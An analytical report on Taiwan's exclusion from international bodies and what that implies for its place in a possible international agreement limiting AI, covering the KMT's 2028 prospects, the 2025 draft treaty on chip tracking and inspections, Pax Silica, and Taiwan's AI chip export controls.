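The KMT has no obvious candidate. Lu was the favourite until her chosen successor in Taichung, Johnny Chiang, the legislator behind the 2016 motion, lost to the DPP. Chiang Wan-an was re-elected in Taipei but has promised to serve his full term. The party will also need a deal with the TPP, which could otherwise split the opposition vote. Chhabra, Remžová and colleagues (2026), in *CEIAS Considers*, note that the TPP increased its council seats from 14 to 34 and helped the KMT hold the north, so it can ask for more in return.

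Cheng's own position is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations calls her Taiwan's most unpopular major politician, and many KMT candidates avoided her during the campaign. According to 朱 (2026), *朱蒲青觀點》雙北勝選難掩敗局 鄭麗文連黨內都擺不平 如何決戰2028？*, some in the party want a special congress to replace her before the end of the year, while others would wait for the results of eight legislative by-elections. But ASPI thinks her rivals' setbacks have left her relatively well placed for the nomination.

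The KMT politician whose language suits Beijing best seems among the least likely to win a national election. A more moderate candidate would have a better chance, but after winning might have to choose between keeping to what they told voters and saying what Beijing wants. If Lai wins re-election, Taiwan will probably stay outside both assemblies until at least 2032, since he is unlikely to seek a breakthrough with Beijing.

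### Does the American departure from the WHO matter?

When the United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after Trump ordered the withdrawal, Taiwan lost its most powerful supporter inside the Assembly. As a member, the United States could vote for Taiwan, speak for it and use its large contributions as leverage, as it did in 1989 to oppose Palestine's membership bid. It can still lobby other governments, but it no longer has a vote or any dues to withhold.

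Other governments have continued to support Taiwan. In May 2026, nine foreign offices backed it in a joint statement, which appears in the Australian Office in Taipei's *Support for Taiwan’s meaningful engagement with the WHO in 2026* (2026). The American Institute in Taiwan was not among them. Seven of the nine represent countries that had joined Washington's appeal to Tedros in 2020, and the other two represent Lithuania and Poland.

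The American departure from the WHO would matter most if the Assembly ever voted on inviting Taiwan, because Taiwan would need every vote it could get. It would matter much less if Beijing had agreed to the invitation. From 2017 to 2025, the United States was still a member and could not get Taiwan invited once. It remains a member of ICAO.

The lobby group FAPA wants the US Senate to pass the Taiwan International Solidarity Act, which challenges Beijing's use of Resolution 2758 to exclude Taiwan. American diplomats could raise that challenge at ICAO, but they would now have to rely on other countries to raise it at the WHA.

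## Could Taiwan's place in an AI agreement depend on who governs Taipei?

Taiwan's place could depend on who governs Taipei if it rested on an invitation that Beijing could block, as its places at the WHA and ICAO did. But Taiwan's chip factories would matter far more to an agreement limiting AI than its health ministry ever did to the WHO, so Beijing might want the factories inspected whichever party governed the island. A change of government would be more likely to end Taipei's say in the agreement than to end the inspections. No agreement of this kind exists yet, so any answer is partly inference from the two earlier cases and from a detailed proposal published in 2025.

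### Why an agreement would need Taiwan

Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips. Software is easy to copy and hide, but only a few factories can make these chips, so governments that wanted to limit AI could start by tracking the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors in AI chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The figure covers the whole company, including its plants in the United States and Japan.

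Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that thinks AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. Their paper contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building such AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

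A technical body would monitor fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, then track each new AI chip until its buyer installed it at a declared site. A factory without this monitoring would have to stop making AI chips.

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. An agreement that relied on tracking chips would need Taiwan, because untracked chips leaving TSMC would defeat it, but a looser agreement, such as one to share safety test results, could work without Taiwan.

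### Taiwan in the 2025 draft

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It could make new decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Taiwan has that leverage, but the draft provides only for states to join, and Beijing could block Taiwan's entry anyway.

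Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Taiwan "complicates our agreement concept" and propose a solution modeled on nuclear arms control. Taiwan considers itself bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Under the proposal, Taiwan would similarly declare itself bound by the AI agreement's principles and accept inspections without signing it.

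Taiwan's government signed the NPT in 1968, when it still held China's seat at the UN, so the claim that Taiwan has not signed is wrong. This makes the precedent more useful, because Taiwan's nuclear duties outlasted its seat and have continued under governments of both parties.

The draft would need changes before Taiwan could adhere in this way. It allows only parties to run factories whose chips could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, and it sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Read literally, these rules would stop TSMC from making AI chips and cut it off from new equipment, including the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Taiwan would have to count as a party for trade purposes, even if it had no say in decisions.

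The technical body would also pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. China's government would receive data from inspections of Taiwan's most important industry, but Taiwan, as a non-party, would have no right to see data from China or anywhere else.

### Who would control entry?

A UN forum would be the hardest for Taiwan's government to enter. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with about 1,500 delegates. The General Assembly created it the year before for the governments of the UN's 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society groups, according to 每经网, a Chinese business news site relaying the state broadcaster.

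Taiwan's government does not fit any of these categories. A Taiwanese company or scholar might, but UN bodies sometimes exclude individuals too, as ICAO did when it refused to accredit Taiwanese journalists. It is unclear whether anyone from Taiwan attended. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) mentions no Taiwanese participants, but Chinese state media would have had little reason to report them.

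Missing the Dialogue probably did Taiwan little harm, because governments went there to talk, not to agree on binding rules. Taiwan's absence would matter more if the Dialogue led to a treaty. Jia Guide, the Chinese ambassador who had argued against Taiwan at the WHA seven weeks earlier, called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). In UN negotiations, Beijing would start with China's only seat, the 1971 resolution and a large bloc of friendly votes. A KMT government might get a guest's place on the old terms, but a DPP government probably would not.

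Washington and Beijing would both control entry to a treaty they led. The 2025 draft would give China an explicit veto, which it does not have at the WHO. But Washington would also have a veto, and could refuse to launch the agreement without an arrangement for Taiwan, a power it did not have at the WHA or ICAO.

How far Washington would push is hard to predict. If it badly wanted China's signature, it might give up Taiwan's title or its place in meetings while insisting on inspections. A KMT government on good terms with Beijing could perhaps win some of that back, but a DPP government would depend almost entirely on American support.

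### Pax Silica

Taiwan's status is also incomplete in Pax Silica, a US-led, non-binding initiative on AI and chip supply chains, even though Beijing has no say over who joins. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, convened its first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The State Department left Taiwan off the list of participants it published the day before. A fact sheet then credited Taiwan with "guest contributions", alongside the European Union, Canada and the OECD.

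Helberg denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan. He told reporters that Taiwan had accepted an American invitation and "was at the table", according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He said Washington had chosen not to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei. Asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, he requested "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis".

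At those economic talks on 27 January 2026, the two sides signed a joint statement endorsing the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration. Helberg called it a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry, the Taipei Times reported. By the second summit, on 25 June, nine more signatories had joined, including the European Union, which had attended as a guest alongside Taiwan six months earlier. Taiwan remained a "non-signatory participant" and sent a deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

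Washington may have held back because it expected Beijing to object to Taiwan's signature. Helberg's remark about sensitive conversations fits that explanation, but the reason he gave was duplication. Either way, Beijing did not set the limit. Taiwan can have an awkward status even in a group run by its main supporter, so excluding Beijing would not by itself give Taipei an equal place.

An election in Taipei would still matter less to Taiwan's place in Pax Silica than to its place at the WHA, because Beijing could not respond by cancelling the invitation. A KMT president might keep a lower profile, since Pax Silica commits its members to reducing excessive dependence on China. Changes in Washington are a greater risk to Taiwan's participation, though the economic talks behind it have been fairly durable. They began in November 2020, near the end of Donald Trump's first term, continued under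 Joe Biden and resumed in January 2026.

Pax Silica could not replace an agreement to limit AI. It leaves out China and exists to secure chip supplies and promote investment. At the June summit, Washington also expected participants to sign a declaration in favour of "pro-growth" AI policies.

### What Taiwan can do without a seat

Taiwan can control its own exports without an invitation from anyone, but its rules on AI chips were still incomplete in early December 2026. In June, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, although American rules already required Washington's permission for them. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that officials were considering stricter controls, at the risk of a rebuke from Beijing.

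In August, prosecutors relied on existing law to charge nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, with using false paperwork to send 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia. The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips. Customs officers seized another 56 servers before they left.

In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled exports, which would make it a crime to send them to China without permission. 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) adds that the restrictions might extend from blacklisted companies, such as Huawei, to every customer in China. Offenders would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

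Kung did not say when the rules would start. In November his ministry planned to align them with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, as Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*. That rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. On 6 December the ministry was still studying wider controls and discussing them with companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*.

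Washington has shaped these controls more than any international body has. The ministry bases them on Taiwan's Trade Act and on the trade agreement Taiwan signed with the United States in February 2026, which cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent. Some in Taiwan want it to keep more independence from Washington in setting the controls. A Taiwanese researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) argued for closing gaps in Taiwan's own list instead of automatically adopting every American designation.

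Export controls would give an AI agreement a legal base in Taiwan, but Taiwan's planned rules are meant to keep chips out of China rather than to track where they go. If China signed the agreement, it would also have to be shown where the chips sold to American companies had gone. Taiwan would need new reporting rules for that, and would have to apply them to its closest partners.

A government elected later could also enforce the controls less strictly or try to take items off the list. Doing so would risk a dispute over the trade agreement, and American rules would still apply to many of the same chips. A KMT president who wanted better relations with Beijing could therefore loosen Taiwan's rules somewhat, but could not reopen the trade alone.

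### A hypothetical seat, renewed each year

Suppose that a KMT president takes office in 2028 and accepts the 1992 consensus, and that Washington, Beijing and other governments then conclude an agreement that tracks AI chips. Taiwan cannot sign it, so each January the head of the agreement's secretariat invites "Chinese Taipei" to take part for the year. The invitation lets Taiwanese officials attend technical meetings and use the chip database, and it provides for inspectors to visit TSMC's factories.

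If a DPP president took office in May 2032 and did not endorse the 1992 Consensus, Taiwan might receive no invitation the following January. The secretariat could explain that members disagree and that it has no mandate to invite Taiwan.

| Part of the arrangement | What happens to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical meetings | Taiwan's attendance ends at once | It rested only on the letter |
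| Taiwan's access to the database | It probably ends | The secretariat could keep it open only under a separate arrangement |
| TSMC's reports on its production | They may continue | The company could still send them, but the secretariat might not accept them |
| Inspectors' visits | They are likely to stop | The secretariat may lack authority to send inspectors, and Taipei may refuse to admit them |
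| Taiwan's export laws | They stay in force | Only Taiwan's own authorities can change them |
| TSMC's contracts and its duties under American rules | They stay in force | They do not depend on Taiwan's seat |

Some technical contact could survive, as Taiwan's contact point with the WHO did. But while health officials can exchange warnings by email, inspectors have to visit in person. Beijing could delay those visits, as it did with WHO experts during SARS.

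A gap in inspections would do lasting damage, whereas Taiwan loses little by missing one WHA if its minister can attend the next. If inspectors miss a year at TSMC, other governments may never establish where that year's chips went. Taiwan's export laws could not fill the gap, because a government that distrusts the United States will want more than Taipei's word that no unrecorded chips went to the United States.

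The consequences would be even harsher under the 2025 draft. TSMC would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approved new monitoring arrangements, and Beijing could veto that approval. On paper, China could turn a dispute over Taiwan's status into a shutdown of the world's main source of AI chips. Washington would probably ignore the rule, arrange its own inspections or leave the agreement.

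### Where the comparison with the WHA breaks down

Governments might not accept a yearly letter as the basis for inspections, though the hypothetical assumes they would. Observers at the WHA take on no obligations, so other governments lost no commitments from Taiwan when its invitations stopped. An AI agreement would require Taiwan to report its production, admit inspectors and block unapproved sales, and other governments would have good reason to insist that these duties not expire every year.

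China would have a particular interest in keeping inspections in Taiwan going. American companies buy many of TSMC's AI chips, and Beijing would want to know how many they had. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If Beijing ended the inspections to punish a DPP government, it would lose its best check on American stockpiles, whereas it lost nothing comparable when it kept a Taiwanese health minister out of the World Health Assembly in Geneva.

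That argument holds only while Beijing values the agreement. If Chinese leaders wanted a way out, or thought other countries would blame Taipei for the breakdown, they could find a dispute over Taiwan's status useful. China's domestic chip industry also matters, because the more AI chips China could make for itself, the less it would suffer if TSMC had to stop production.

Beijing could also want the agreement to cover the factories without involving Taipei's government. It might claim that China's signature already bound Taiwan, much as the WHO classified the island under China in an internal memo in 2010. But Beijing cannot order TSMC to admit inspectors. It would need Taipei's cooperation, probably through an intermediary such as the United States, which plays that role in the nuclear agreement.

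The inspections would therefore probably rest on a lasting technical agreement, and Taiwan's place in meetings on something weaker, though this is only an inference. An election in Taipei could end Taiwan's attendance without affecting the inspectors' work. Taiwan would be following rules it could no longer discuss, as it already does in aviation, but it would also have foreign inspectors in its factories.

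Taiwan's government could refuse such terms. No Taiwanese government was willing to accept the demeaning arrangement of attending the WHA as part of Beijing's delegation. Under the 2025 draft, a large training run anywhere in the agreement's territory would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. If Taiwan accepted the same rules, Chinese officials would help decide what some of its data centres could do.

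The draft's provisions on force would be even harder for Taipei to accept. As a last resort, a party could take military action to destroy AI hardware if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The target would not have to be a party to the agreement. The draft forbids using this power as a pretext for seizing territory. The Council would review each action, but it decides by consensus, so China could block a finding against itself. Neither the KMT nor the DPP could easily accept terms that gave Beijing a legal argument for striking Taiwanese factories.

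A refusal by Taiwan would have far more effect than one in Geneva, because it would leave most of the world's AI chip production outside the agreement. Taiwan would still find the threat difficult to use, because it depends on the United States for its security and TSMC needs foreign machinery, which the draft would deny to outsiders. Threatening to withhold cooperation would also undermine the message Taiwan gave at a trade show in September 2026, where it presented itself as a democratic and reliable supplier willing to share the benefits of its chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

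Taiwan's bargaining position would be strongest before the agreement took effect. Once inspectors were working in its factories, Taipei could not expel them without risking its customers and its relations with Washington. Its leverage could also shrink as TSMC builds more plants abroad.

### Protecting a seat from the next election

A place written into the founding text would protect Taiwan best. Taiwan has this at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules admit any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy. Taiwan joined on that basis in 2002, weeks after China and under a DPP president, and has remained a member under both parties. An AI agreement could create a similar category for any jurisdiction that controls its own chip production, so members wouldn't have to decide whether Taiwan was a state.

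The drawback is that governments would have to settle Taiwan's name and rights before they could sign, and a dispute over either could delay limits they considered urgent. Beijing might refuse because, unlike at the WHA, it could not withdraw Taiwan's place later. It accepted Taiwan's membership category at the WTO when it badly wanted to join the organisation itself, so its consent might again depend on how much it wanted the agreement.

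Under the 2025 draft, Taiwan's place would be very secure if it had one from the start. Amendments need the Council's consensus, so Washington alone could block Taiwan's removal. But Beijing alone could also block its later addition, so American negotiators who put off the question would probably fail to get Taiwan a place.

If Taiwan could not get a place in the agreement's text, the text could at least let invited participants stay until members voted to remove them. Beijing would then have to openly propose removing Taiwan and win the vote, as Palestine's opponents would have to at the WHA. Beijing would have a good chance of winning in a large assembly that decided by simple majority, judging by Taiwan's heavy defeats at the WHA. Requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters majority would protect Taiwan better.

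A high threshold would also make it harder to remove a participant that broke the rules, so the agreement would need separate penalties for violations. Many governments would dislike having to choose between Washington and Beijing in a recorded vote. Beijing holds that Taiwan may take part only with its approval, so it might object that the rule gave Taiwan a right to stay.

The agreement would also have to treat losing a seat differently from withdrawing. Under the 2025 draft, a state that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If the same rule applied to expelled participants, a vote on Taiwan's status could require Taiwan to dismantle its main industry.

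A less ambitious safeguard would keep the technical duties in force if the seat lapsed. Taiwan could sign a separate agreement with the secretariat and the United States, modeled on the one for its nuclear inspections, that didn't need yearly renewal. Inspectors would keep working and TSMC would keep reporting whichever party won in Taipei. Beijing might still refuse, because signing directly with Taipei could imply that Taiwan's government had the authority to make treaties. But Beijing has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for decades, and this safeguard would preserve the inspections and reporting, the part of Taiwan's participation it needed most.

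If Taiwan's duties continued without its seat, Taiwan would bear most of the burden. Beijing could exclude its officials without losing anything, and other governments would have less reason to object. Taipei could ask for some rights to continue as well, such as access to the database, advance notice of rule changes and a say in which inspectors entered its factories. It could reasonably ask for the same right to approve inspectors that the 2025 draft gives a party under a challenge inspection, which is made at short notice on suspicion of a violation.

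Taipei might instead insist that its duties end whenever it loses its seat. Beijing would then have much to lose by withdrawing its consent, and Taiwan's place would be safer whichever party governed in Taipei. But if Beijing withdrew its consent anyway, the inspections would stop. Governments that feared an AI catastrophe would probably prefer to keep the inspectors in Taiwan's factories, even if that left Taiwan's officials with less protection.
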